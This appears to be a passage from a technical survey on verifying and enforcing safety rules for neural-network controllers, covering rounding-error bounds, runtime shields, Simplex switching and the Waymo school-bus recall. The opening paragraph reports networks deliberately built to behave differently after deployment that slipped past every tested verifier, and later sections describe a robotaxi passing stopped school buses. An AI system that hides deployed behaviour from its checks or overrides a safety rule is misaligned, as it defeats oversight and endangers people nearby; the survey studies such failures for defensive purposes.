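Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They used five networks that they had deliberately made to behave differently once deployed, and every configuration failed to detect this in at least two of them. They don't offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect any such tool to need strong assumptions about the machine.

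The danger seems much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested the guarantees of a formally verified robustness checker on three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic. A search found no counterexamples among the test images at the sizes of image change for which people normally use the checker, though counterexamples did exist for changes of about two millionths or less. The guarantees therefore held in practice only because the rounding errors, which the checker never examines, happened to be small.

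### How much error a proof can absorb

Let *f* be the network that the verifier checked and *g* the one that runs on the machine. Suppose that *f*(*x*) is at most 1.0 for every input in the set *X*, and that *g*(*x*) never differs from *f*(*x*) by more than *e* on that set. Then:

*g*(*x*) ≤ 1.0 + *e*

The hand-worked controller had a proved maximum command of 1.0, and the limit was 1.05. With a deployment error of up to 0.04, the command stays within the limit, at or below 1.04. If the error can be as large as 0.08, the command could reach 1.08, so the proof no longer shows that the car follows the rule. The car might still follow it, since the error may be smaller where the command is highest.

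The bound *e* must hold for every input in *X*, so the largest difference seen in tests can't serve as *e*. The engineer must also know the margin below the limit. If a verifier proves a limit of 1.05, the true maximum could still be 1.0499. To leave room for an error of 0.04, the engineer should use the verifier to prove a limit of 1.01.

When a network picks the action with the lowest score, as ACAS Xu does, one score may be too high by *e* while another is too low by *e*, so the gap between them must exceed 2*e* to guarantee the same choice. In a closed loop the error recurs at every step, so a reachability tool must widen the network's output range by *e* each time. The crosswind proof needs only one check, that the network deviates from its target by less than 1.25. If a verifier proves that the deviation stays below 1.2, the deployed version may add up to 0.05.

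To calculate *e*, an analyst can follow the error through the network. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most some factor α, and adds at most β through its own rounding:

*D*(next) = α*D* + β

If α is 3 and β is 0.00001 in every layer, the error after five layers is at most 0.00121, far less than the controller's margin. Rounding errors in a 16-bit format are about 8,000 times larger, so the same calculation gives a bound of about 10, which is too large to be useful.

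Murray proved a detailed version of this bound in the theorem prover Rocq. It holds for any order of additions within a unit, so it covers the variation that interval arithmetic cannot handle. It applies to networks made only of fully connected layers, with activation functions that add no rounding, such as ReLU. The method also checks that no number grows too large for the format.

Accounting for rounding errors reduces the number of guarantees. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the share of test images with a robustness guarantee fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%. The colour photographs contain more numbers, which makes the calculated rounding errors larger relative to the image changes under study. Network size does not explain the drop, because a network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage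 points on handwritten characters. With 16-bit arithmetic, the method could not produce any guarantees.

Measurements can recover some of this loss without weakening the proof. Murray runs the network on the same image in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Adding the measured difference to the very small proved error of the 64-bit run gives a sound bound on the 32-bit error for that image. The 64-bit run also gives tighter limits on the numbers inside the network for nearby images. With both improvements, the CIFAR-10 figure rose to 32.95%.

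### Networks with fewer bits

Quantisation saves memory and energy by storing a network's weights, and often the values passed between its layers, with fewer bits. According to *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022), Tesla's self-driving chip stores all of a network's weights and data as 8-bit integers.

A common scheme multiplies each number by a power of two, rounds to the nearest whole number, and limits the result to the permitted range. With a multiplier of 64, a weight of −0.1 becomes −6, which stands for −0.09375. The example unit in the first section had a weight of −0.1 on the distance and gave an output of 2 at 50 metres. With the rounded weight, it gives about 2.3. With a multiplier of 4, the weight becomes 0 and the unit ignores distance.

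QEBVerif calculates how far a quantised network's output can differ from the original's. It bounds the difference directly, layer by layer, and uses a mixed-integer solver if the result is too loose. If it bounded the two outputs separately and subtracted, two identical networks with outputs between 0 and 1 would appear to differ by as much as 1. In a small example, the greatest error was 0.067 with everything quantised and 0.044 with only the weights quantised. The comfort rule's margin of 0.05 would cover only the second error.

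The alternative is to verify the quantised network directly, without comparing it to the original. Adding whole numbers is exact unless the total overflows, so the order of additions doesn't affect the result. But this needs solvers that work with bits or whole numbers, and the fastest network verifiers are built for real numbers. If the chip uses whole numbers anyway, direct verification seems the better choice for a small controller. For a larger one, the only practical option may be to verify the original network and bound its difference from the quantised one.

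### Checking the program and the build

In principle, a software verifier could check the network's C code, including its rounding, and close much of the gap in one step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code, allowing 15 minutes of processor time for each. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% and a wrong answer for 3%, and reached no conclusion on the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers (371) but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC, which the researchers behind the study help develop, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. PeSCo made the most worrying errors, declaring ten unsafe programs safe. The tools couldn't reliably handle more than one layer at a time, so for now this approach suits individual functions such as SoftSign better than whole controllers.

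CompCert, a verified compiler for C, comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code does, so it can't introduce an error by rearranging the arithmetic. It targets ordinary processors, not graphics processors, and leaves out some optimisations that make other compilers' programs faster. It also preserves any mistake already in the source, such as a missing "+ 4".

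Engineers can also run the same inputs through the verified network and the finished machine, and compare the outputs. This takes little effort and catches gross errors, such as wrong scaling or swapped inputs, that a rounding analysis would miss. Exact agreement is usually unrealistic. *TAO* (2025), a method for checking network computations on hardware that the user doesn't control, accepts results within a tolerance for each operation and traces a disagreement to the operation that caused it. Some of its tolerances come from measured errors, so passing the check doesn't prove that a result is correct. Other systems force the hardware to give identical results every time, but *TAO* notes that this reduces speed and takes engineering effort.

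None of these checks helps if the car later loads a different file. A signed build prevents this by having the manufacturer attach a cryptographic signature to the approved software, so that the car runs only software whose signature matches. The signature should cover the weights, the scaling code and the libraries together, because a change to any of them can invalidate the proof. The manufacturer also has to protect the signing key. A matching signature identifies the software but doesn't show that it is correct.

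*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a more flexible check for networks that change after approval. A cryptographic proof shows, without revealing the weights, that the new network differs from the approved one only in permitted ways, such as weight changes below a stated size. Small weight changes can still alter a decision, so the approver also needs a bound on how much they can change the output.

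### What an update invalidates

Updates can unintentionally change behaviour, as a Waymo software release did around school buses. Repeating the original training may not recover the verified network, so the manufacturer has to keep the verified weights. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* cites a 2.9% difference in accuracy when researchers reproduced the same training run on different platforms.

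How much needs rechecking depends on the change:

| Change | What engineers must recheck |
|---|---|
| New weights | The network's property, the deployment error, and any reachability analysis that used the old network |
| New compiler, library or processor | The deployment error and the timing |
| New camera or image-processing code | The evidence about perception, the scaling of inputs and the timing |
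| New brakes or a heavier load | The plant model and every closed-loop proof that uses it |
| Wider operating conditions | Every proof and test, for the added conditions |

Splitting a proof into parts, as Daggitt and colleagues did for the crosswind car, reduces the work needed after retraining. An engineer has to check the required property again for the new network, but the argument about wind and sensors still holds because it applies to any network with that property. A reachability analysis isn't divided this way, because it uses the particular network to calculate every step.

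*Learning to Formulate* (2026), which concerns the design of AI computing infrastructure, presents a method that automates this kind of bookkeeping. The method records which definitions, assumptions and earlier results each proof uses. After a change, it rechecks everything that depends directly or indirectly on the changed item and keeps the rest. This is sound only if the record is complete. If nobody recorded that an error bound assumed a certain mathematical library, the method would wrongly keep the bound when the library changed.

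The network check can also reuse earlier work. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, which saves how a branch-and-bound verifier divided the original problem. For an updated network with the same architecture, IVAN starts from the divisions that helped most and recalculates the bounds for each part, so a bad update still fails the check. In the two-unit controller, for example, the split at *x* = 0.5 would still work if retraining multiplied the first unit's contribution by 1.02, and the new maximum would be 1.03. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting afresh on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu.

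If the network stays the same but the property or the range of inputs changes, a verifier can skip combinations of "on" and "off" units that it ruled out in an earlier run. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) gives conditions under which this is sound. A combination that is impossible for gaps of 45 to 100 metres is also impossible for gaps of 60 to 80, but may be possible at 30.

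Reusing earlier proofs doesn't always save time. One method stores a "template", a range of values at a middle layer from which the verifier has already proved the property. If the values in a new problem fall inside that range, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In a seven-layer network with a template after the third layer, each match saves about 57% of the work. If 40% of problems match, the total saving is about 23%, minus the time spent making and searching the templates. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, found that match rates vary widely and that templates sometimes slow verification down. When different problems leave different units undecided, a template wide enough to cover many problems is often too loose to prove anything. Their tool uses templates only when it predicts they will help, which made it 1.13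 times as fast on average as an earlier template method.

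## Enforcing the rule during operation

Most of the proofs described so far cover small networks that read a few numbers, but many machines run much larger ones. Engineers can leave the network unproved and use it only to propose actions. A small component, the shield, checks each proposal before it reaches the motors and replaces any that would break the rule. The engineers then need a proof about the shield and the machine, so the network can be any size. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that the checking component can reject outdated proposals and can run faster than the network.

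### A braking shield

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and a shield checks the network's command every 0.1 seconds. The car can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. Its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and then slow it by 5 metres per second squared. Once the shield approves a command, it can't intervene until the next check, so it has to allow for the worst command the network could give:

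- Accelerating for 0.1 seconds takes the car 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres and raises its speed to 10.2.
- While the brakes respond, the car covers 10.2 × 0.2 = 2.04 metres.
- Braking to a halt takes another 10.2² / (2 × 5) = 10.40 metres.

The total is 13.45 metres, so the shield must start braking once the gap falls below about 13.5 metres. If it does, the car can still stop in time at every later check and never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the network outputs. This is a control envelope like those in VerSAILLE, but the shield enforces it, so nobody has to prove that the network stays within it.

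On a wet road the brakes might slow the car at only 3 metres per second squared. The last step then takes 10.2² / (2 × 3) = 17.34 metres, and the total rises to 20.4 metres. A shield built for dry roads still lets the car accelerate when it is 13.5 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits the obstacle at about 6.4 metres per second. This happens because the shield's model of the brakes is wrong, even though its program has no bug. Engineers could use the 20.4-metre threshold on all roads, but on dry ones the shield would then interrupt the network 7 metres earlier than necessary. They could also switch between two thresholds, but safety would then depend on detecting the wet road.

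### Switching to a trusted controller

The braking shield is a simple case of the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. It has three parts: the unproved controller, a simpler trusted one, and a decision module that switches between them. At each step:

1. The unproved controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state to which the command would lead.
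3. If the trusted controller could recover from that state, the command goes through.
4. If not, the trusted controller takes over, and keeps control until the machine is well inside its safe region.

The trusted controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it is certain to recover. Engineers usually compute a smaller region in which they can prove recovery, and the decision module switches to the trusted controller at the edge of that smaller region. If the smaller region is much too small, the trusted controller is in control most of the time.

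Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a Simplex system for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. One of its two trusted controllers can recover from larger errors, and the other drives faster. In 4,000 simulated runs, they reversed the unproved controller's steering for three seconds. Predicting one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.99 metres of the path in every run.

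On the physical robot, the same one-step prediction let it stray by up to 11.4 metres. The model left out wheel slip and motor delays, so the trusted controller took over too late. Predicting 0.5 seconds ahead still allowed a few violations. Only predicting 0.75 seconds ahead kept the robot within its limit in every configuration, with a maximum deviation of 0.68 metres. Jäger and colleagues found the 0.75-second figure by experiment, so the proof about the ideal robot doesn't cover it. They suggest adding slip and delays to the model and proving the result again.

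A neural network trained on human driving then controlled the robot, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. In three runs on an outdoor track, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the trusted controller took over about once per run, for about a second at most. The decision module took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most, out of the 50 available.

A Simplex system also has to keep working when the network's software crashes or an attacker takes it over. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used two isolated virtual machines on one chip. One ran the network under ordinary Linux with internet access, and the other contained the monitor, the trusted controller and the connection to the motors. If the network's command arrives late, the trusted controller can act in its place. In one test, the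 researchers threw a cardboard box in front of a moving rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within 0.1 seconds.

Some designs blend the two controllers' commands instead of switching, which gives smoother motion. Jäger and colleagues point out that the commands can cancel. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it.

### Blocking or correcting single actions

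*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a program can compute the shield from a model when a machine has a limited number of states and actions. The program calculates the risk of breaking the rule for every action in every state, then removes the actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. The policy chooses among the rest. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed their drone's policy before the flight, whereas this kind of shield would leave the policy unchanged and remove the risky moves near the playground during the flight.

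In one demonstration, agents had to cross a slippery grid containing lava. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and broke the rule only a few times. An agent without a shield also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it slipped into the lava throughout training.

The table of risks grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so this method doesn't suit a robot with dozens of joints. A control barrier filter needs no table. It uses a safety margin, like the barrier certificates in closed-loop proofs, and limits how fast the margin may shrink. It then picks the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed.

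For the car on a dry road, the margin is the gap minus the distance needed to stop:

*M* = *d* − 0.2*v* − *v*²/10

At 16 metres and 10 metres per second, *M* is 16 − 2 − 10 = 4 metres. If the filter lets *M* shrink by at most 30% per step, *M* must be at least 2.8 metres at the next step. The network's proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² would leave only 2.55 metres, so the filter commands about 0.88 m/s², the largest acceleration that leaves 2.8. The car slows its approach gradually, well before the 13.5 metres at which the first shield would have braked hard.

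*M* contains the same assumption about the brakes, so this filter also fails on a wet road. Some filters allow for limited error in the model. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports tests of one on a humanoid robot that weighed 102 kilograms but was modeled as weighing 96. The filter handled balancing on one leg, staying inside a workspace, and avoiding obstacles while a person steered the robot remotely.

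*Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the hard limit with a penalty, so that a filter can also handle norms such as fairness that are hard to state exactly. The filter minimises the squared change to the command plus a weight times the size of the violation, so it can still break the limit if the weight is too small. In the example above, with a weight of 1 on each unit of acceleration over the limit, the filter would choose 1.5, which exceeds the limit of 0.88. The weight must be at least 2.24 to keep the car within the limit.

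Batzorig and colleagues also object that filters judge one action at a time and miss harm that builds up. A care robot, for example, might be allowed to interrupt a patient once, but not forty times in an hour. The objection is fair for a filter that sees only the present state, but a shield can handle such a rule if its state includes a count of recent interruptions. In their own comparison table, they credit shields built from temporal logic with evaluating whole runs.

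### Checking that the world still fits the proof

None of these designs would detect the wet road. ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, addresses this by deriving monitors from a model already proved safe. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), engineers use these monitors much like those in Simplex, but ModelPlex monitors come with a proof of their own correctness and also check whether the machine's surroundings comply with the model.

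The monitor is a formula about two successive measurements that is true if the verified model allows the machine to get from the first to the second. For the braking car, one part of the formula checks the command before the car carries it out, and rejects any acceleration that leaves too little room to stop. Another part checks what happened afterwards. The proof assumed that full braking lowers the speed by at least 0.5 metres per second every 0.1 seconds. If full braking lowers it only from 10.2 to 9.9 metres per second in that time, the car has done something the model rules out, and the proof no longer applies.

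This alarm comes too late for the car that began braking just below 13.5 metres, which by then has 9.4 metres left and needs 16.3 to stop. The alarm is still useful for the rest of the journey, because the car can slow down and keep larger gaps. A monitor can detect a broken assumption only when the machine does something that tests it, so engineers could get an earlier warning by, for example, having the car brake firmly on a clear stretch of road when it starts to rain.

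Measurements also contain errors, and a monitor that didn't account for them would raise false alarms or miss real violations. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to machines whose sensors don't reveal the exact state.

### Enforcing a care robot's rules

While the shields above enforce physical limits, SLEEC@run.time enforces the social and ethical rules with "unless" clauses described earlier. De Sanctis and colleagues built the system for their diabetes-care robot. The nine rules cover training sessions, meals and personal data. For instance, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why it can't provide any, unless the patient's glucose is low, in which case it gives an approved snack and tells the nurse.

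A monitor turns sensor readings into statements such as "the room is too warm". An enforcer runs an executable model of the rules on these statements and returns the robot's obligations, such as "alert the nurse". A third component translates each obligation into tasks, which override the robot's existing plans once the robot can safely switch to them.

The rules are separate from the rest of the software, so people can change them while the robot is running. They revise the wording, translate it into a new model, and check the model for conflicts, such as one duty to open a door and another to close it at the same time. They then upload the model without altering the enforcer. A clinic could adapt the rules this way to a new ward or a particular patient. Each upload changes what the robot will do, so it needs the same checks as the original rules.

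De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system on 750 random combinations of conditions, and it returned the expected obligation every time. The delay averaged 76 milliseconds and never exceeded 104. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds, and messages and supporting software took the rest. Evaluation time grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but the robot's rules have only 23, and evaluating about 300 still took under 0.3 seconds. A delay of 76 milliseconds doesn't matter for a reminder to eat, but a car moving at 10 metres per second would travel about three-quarters of a metre in that time.

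The perfect score shows only that the software follows its rules, which may themselves be wrong. One rule applies at mealtimes to a patient who isn't ready to eat. By default, the robot reminds the patient to eat, but the rule lists three exceptions. If the patient is asleep, the robot wakes them gently and alerts the nurse if that fails within five minutes. If the patient is in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs the nurse. If the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia, it alerts the nurse. The enforcer applies each exception only when the one before it also applies, so the last one counts only for a patient in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia therefore gets a reminder to eat. The test counts that response as correct because its expected answers nest the exceptions in the same way.

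De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not cover every ethically relevant situation. In the 750 tests, they supplied the conditions directly instead of using the robot's sensors. They also ran the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, which displayed exercises and asked the patient what to do next. That prototype doesn't yet implement time limits, so it can't enforce the five-minute limit in the mealtime rule.

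### Shared perception

A shield that gets its information from the same camera as the network will often make the same mistake. If the perception system reports an obstacle 30 metres away when it is 10 metres away, the braking shield allows the acceleration. If the system doesn't detect the flashing lights on a school bus, a shield for the school-bus rule lets the car drive past.

One option is to have the shield rely on a simpler sensor. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the monitor and trusted controller use only a laser scanner, which measures distance directly without a trained network. The rover uses its camera only to detect a printed code that marks the end of the course. The steering network uses the same scanner, so a scanner fault would still affect both it and the shield, but errors from an image-reading network can't affect either. This works well for preventing collisions, but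 detecting the school bus's flashing lights would require a different second source, such as a radio signal from the bus.

Zheng and colleagues propose a perception system that can output "unknown". This also helps, because the shield can then slow the car when the camera is dirty, but it doesn't help when the system gives a wrong output with high confidence.

### Duties to act

A safety filter that only enforces prohibitions may keep a machine from doing its job, because a machine that never moves breaks no rule against collisions. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a four-legged robot that has to jump a 25-centimetre gap. The researchers gave the robot a policy that only walks forward and tested three learned filters in 1,000 simulated attempts each. With a filter that only prevented failures such as falls, the robot completed the jump in 0.7% of attempts.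 With one that also required it to reach the far side, it got across in 87% of attempts but often fell after landing, so only 63% succeeded. With a third that required it to reach the far side and remain safe there, 87% succeeded. The researchers also demonstrated a successful jump on a real robot.

The third filter first estimates the landing states from which the robot can stay safe indefinitely, then the states from which it can reach one of those. It rejects any action that would make success impossible. The proof assumes exact values, and Oh and colleagues say that its guarantees don't automatically extend to the learned estimates the robot uses. Even with exact values, the proof shows only that the filter keeps success possible, not that it makes the robot jump.

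A deadline makes a duty easier to enforce. Suppose a care robot must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm, and placing the call takes 10 seconds. A shield can treat reaching 110 seconds without starting the call as a state to avoid, and start the call itself at that moment. If a duty has no deadline, such as "eventually return to the charging station", the shield has no definite moment to step in, because the robot could always comply later.

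### When no permitted action exists

The braking shield keeps the car out of states from which it can't stop, but only for obstacles it has already detected. If a child steps out 8 metres ahead of a car moving at 10 metres per second, every command leads to a collision, because the car travels 2 metres before the brakes respond and another 10 while stopping. A filter that searches for the closest safe command won't find one, so its programmers must decide in advance what it does in that case. Jäger and colleagues warn that the same failure can happen when constraints conflict or a motor reaches its limit.

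When no action is safe, the usual approach is to choose the least harmful one. Full braking would reduce the car's speed at impact from 10 to about 6.3 metres per second. A filter that only reported an error and passed on the network's command might not brake at all. *FAITH* (2026) describes a learned filter that aims for the action with the lowest predicted peak harm when it finds no safe one. In a demonstration, a humanoid robot recovered from a light push without touching the boxes around it. The paper offers no formal guarantee and no statistics from the physical robot, so the demonstration is only an illustration.

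Choosing the least harmful action also requires ranking harms, so the designers again face the problem of ordering rules. Most people would agree that a car should brake for a child in the road. But if the car can avoid hitting the child only by swerving towards a cyclist, someone must have decided beforehand what the shield should do.

### What intervention costs

Each correction can put the machine in a state its network was not trained on. *Intervention-Robust VLA* measured the effect on a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, always with an obstacle in the way. Without a filter, every run ended in a collision. A barrier filter prevented all collisions, but one model's completion rate fell from 30% to 5% on the sponge task and from 45% to 5% on the drawer task.

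The researchers then trained the model on the same number of demonstrations but varied the movements to approach from the left, from the right or along a curve. With the filter on, the model finished 65% and 75% of runs without a collision. Demonstrations of getting around an obstacle raised these rates to 75% and 90%. The filter relied on a learned detector to find the obstacle, so the collision-free record also depends on that detector working.

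Designers can also reduce interventions by making the shield less cautious, which adds some risk. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only about two metres wide. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports a simulated hopping robot whose shield intervened at every step. The robot stayed safe throughout, but the backup controller was choosing every action. Safety results should therefore include the number of interventions.

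People may also credit the network with safety that the shield provides. A policy trained behind a shield never experiences the results of the actions the shield blocks, so it may never learn to avoid them. *FAITH* deliberately trains its policy on task reward alone and leaves safety to the filter, which keeps the two goals from competing but doesn't teach the policy to act safely on its own. The robot-arm policies were trained on demonstrations without the filter, but they also depended on it. With the filter off, the policy trained on varied movements avoided collisions in 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% with unfamiliar ones.

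The network's reliance on the shield is a problem mainly if someone later disables the shield to improve performance, or copies the network into a machine that doesn't have one. A manufacturer can make the machine stop whenever the shield isn't working. Testing the network in simulation with the shield off would show how much of the safety depends on the shield.

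## Testing before release and monitoring in service

Nobody can yet prove that a car driven by camera images obeys the school-bus rule, and a shield that relies on the same cameras is subject to the same errors. Manufacturers of such cars therefore depend on tests before release and records from the road afterwards. This evidence can prove that a car breaks a rule. It can also put an upper bound on how often the car breaks it, but only for the software and situations sampled.

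### Searching for failures in simulation

Falsification uses the signed margin from signal temporal logic, which is negative when a run breaks the rule, to choose what to simulate next. Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second, 42 metres apart. The leader brakes to a halt, and the follower starts braking half a second later at 5 metres per second squared. If the rule is that they must not collide, the margin is the smallest gap between them. A search program varies how hard the leader brakes:

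| Leader's braking (m/s²) | Smallest gap (m) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 27 |
| 6 | 12 |
| 7 | 1.3 |
| 7.2 | −0.5 |

The gap shrinks each time, so the program keeps going in the same direction, and its fourth run is a counterexample.

Random simulation would also find this failure. If the leader's braking is equally likely to take any value from 2 to 8, about one run in seven ends in a collision. But if the collision also required a certain slope and a certain tyre condition, each present in a tenth of runs, only about one run in 700 would end in one. A search guided by the margin can find the failure in far fewer runs.

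A program that searches for failures by reducing the margin can get stuck where the margin is small but never negative, so engineers run it from many starting points. The margin also doesn't help find failures that have an on-off trigger. For example, a car waiting behind a simulated school bus has the same margin until its software makes it move.

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) speeds up the search by first ruling out runs that cannot fail. A control program with three branches that runs ten times can follow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences of branches. RampoNN groups these sequences by the range of commands each branch can produce. One neural network predicts how the machine will move, another calculates the margin, and reachability analysis bounds the margin for a whole group at once. RampoNN discards the groups whose margin is always positive and searches the rest, starting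 with those most likely to fail.

RampoNN sped up the discovery of failures by up to 98.27% on a water tank and a car engine. If that figure is a cut in search time, an hour's search would take about a minute in the best case. Both machines ran conventional control programs, and the neural network modeled their physics. The method also assumes that someone has supplied a limit on the network's prediction error. If the actual error exceeds that limit, RampoNN may discard a group that contains a real failure.

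Every simulator differs from reality in some way. The delivery robot with the Simplex system, for example, strayed much further from its path on a real floor than in simulation. These differences can make engineers waste time on failures that could never happen or, more seriously, release a controller with a failure that the simulator can't produce. Engineers can check a simulator against recorded runs, as they would a plant model. If the simulated gap in an emergency stop is sometimes 1.2 metres larger than the real one, they shouldn't count a test as passed when the simulated gap exceeds the required minimum by only 1 metre.

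### Which situations to test

A test scenario describes a situation with some details left variable. Suppose engineers testing how a car responds to a stopped school bus distinguish three directions of approach, seven models of bus, three lighting conditions, three combinations of lamps and stop arm, and whether another vehicle is waiting behind the car. That makes 3 × 7 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 378 combinations.

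If that is too many to stage, the engineers can choose a smaller set of tests that includes every pair of details at least once, such as each bus model with each direction of approach. This takes at least 21 tests and usually not many more. The smaller set can miss a failure that occurs only when three details combine, such as one bus model approaching from a side street at dusk.

A coverage figure also depends on the list of details. The engineers could run all 378 combinations and still miss a failure caused by something not on the list, such as the software's prediction of what the bus will do next.

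### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a car fails in each encounter with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of *n* encounters without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the record must be so long that a car with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

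*n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.9999 = 29,955.8

The car therefore needs 29,956 encounters without a failure. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the failure rate, which gives 30,000 here and 3 million for a rate of 1 in a million. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,400.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman estimates that Waymo has about 200 cars in Austin, Texas. If each car met one signalling bus every school day, the fleet would have 1,000 encounters a week and would need 30 school weeks, most of a school year, to collect a long enough record. This is only an illustration, because the true number of encounters isn't public.

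Short tests can easily miss a serious problem. A document published by the Oregon Legislature quotes a school official who lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations occurred after the test. If the cars made 240 approaches during the test and their true failure rate was 1.5 in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been only 30%.

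The calculation is also valid only if the encounters are independent. Twenty mornings without a violation at the same bus stop are little evidence of how the controller will behave at a stop on a wider road, or at one where low sun shines straight into the camera.

### What an update does to the record

By July 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about 2 million a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In August, the company released the software that later led to a recall. Koopman points out that the cars drove most of those miles on other software versions, so the miles are doubtful evidence about the current version.

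The old record still has some value, since an update to the planning software leaves the brakes as they were. But to count old encounters towards a claim about the new software, engineers have to show that the new software would have behaved the same way, which they can do by replaying recorded encounters through it. Suppose the old version's record supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and the new version makes the same decision as the old one in another 29,956 recorded encounters. Engineers can then claim that the new version's failure rate is below 2 in 10,000, but with 90% confidence instead of 95%, because each of the two results has a 5% chance of being wrong.

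In a replay, the other vehicles don't react to what the car does. This matters little for the school-bus rule, where the right action is to stand still. If an update made a car fail in 1.5 of every 1,000 encounters, replaying 2,000 encounters would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. Waymo's recall report doesn't describe the tests the company ran before the August release.

### How stopped cars came to drive on

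Waymo designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, the feature had not caused this problem around school buses before that release. As Koopman observes, a school bus doesn't leave until it has closed its door and turned off its signals, so the car had no reason to move.

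The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. The car received no citation, and Waymo learned of the event from its own monitoring.

On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped bus, paused, and drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off. A news report on this event led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Neither document states whether the two descriptions refer to the same event. According to aggregoctt's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, a copy of a TechCrunch article, Waymo said the car in Atlanta could not see the bus's lights or stop sign.

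In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The company decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The fix stops the software from ranking "don't obstruct" above "stay stopped for a signalling school bus". On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions.

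A model checker might have found this fault without any driving. If a fifth statement, "the car is obstructing a priority vehicle", is added to the four in the formal school-bus rule, a decision module can receive 32 different readings. In one of them, the bus is signalling, the car is stationary, nothing has released it, and it is obstructing a priority vehicle. If the module responds by moving the car, it breaks the rule. The checker would have tried that reading even if it almost never occurred on the road, which seems to have been true before August. This would work only if Waymo's software makes the choice in a separate module, and the company hasn't disclosed whether it does.

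### After the fix

On 5 November, Waymo assured the Austin school district that updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five came after the assurance, including one in which a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m.

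Some of the cars in those five violations may still have been running the old software, so the violations don't show that the fix failed. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the district's videos end on 14 November, three days before the last cars received the new version.

In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA's Tanya Topka (2025) asked Waymo on 24 November whether it would stop driving during school bus hours and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall but kept the cars running. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman argues that Waymo should instead have excluded school buses from its operating conditions until it had solved the problem, for example by avoiding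 bus routes at the times that school districts publish.

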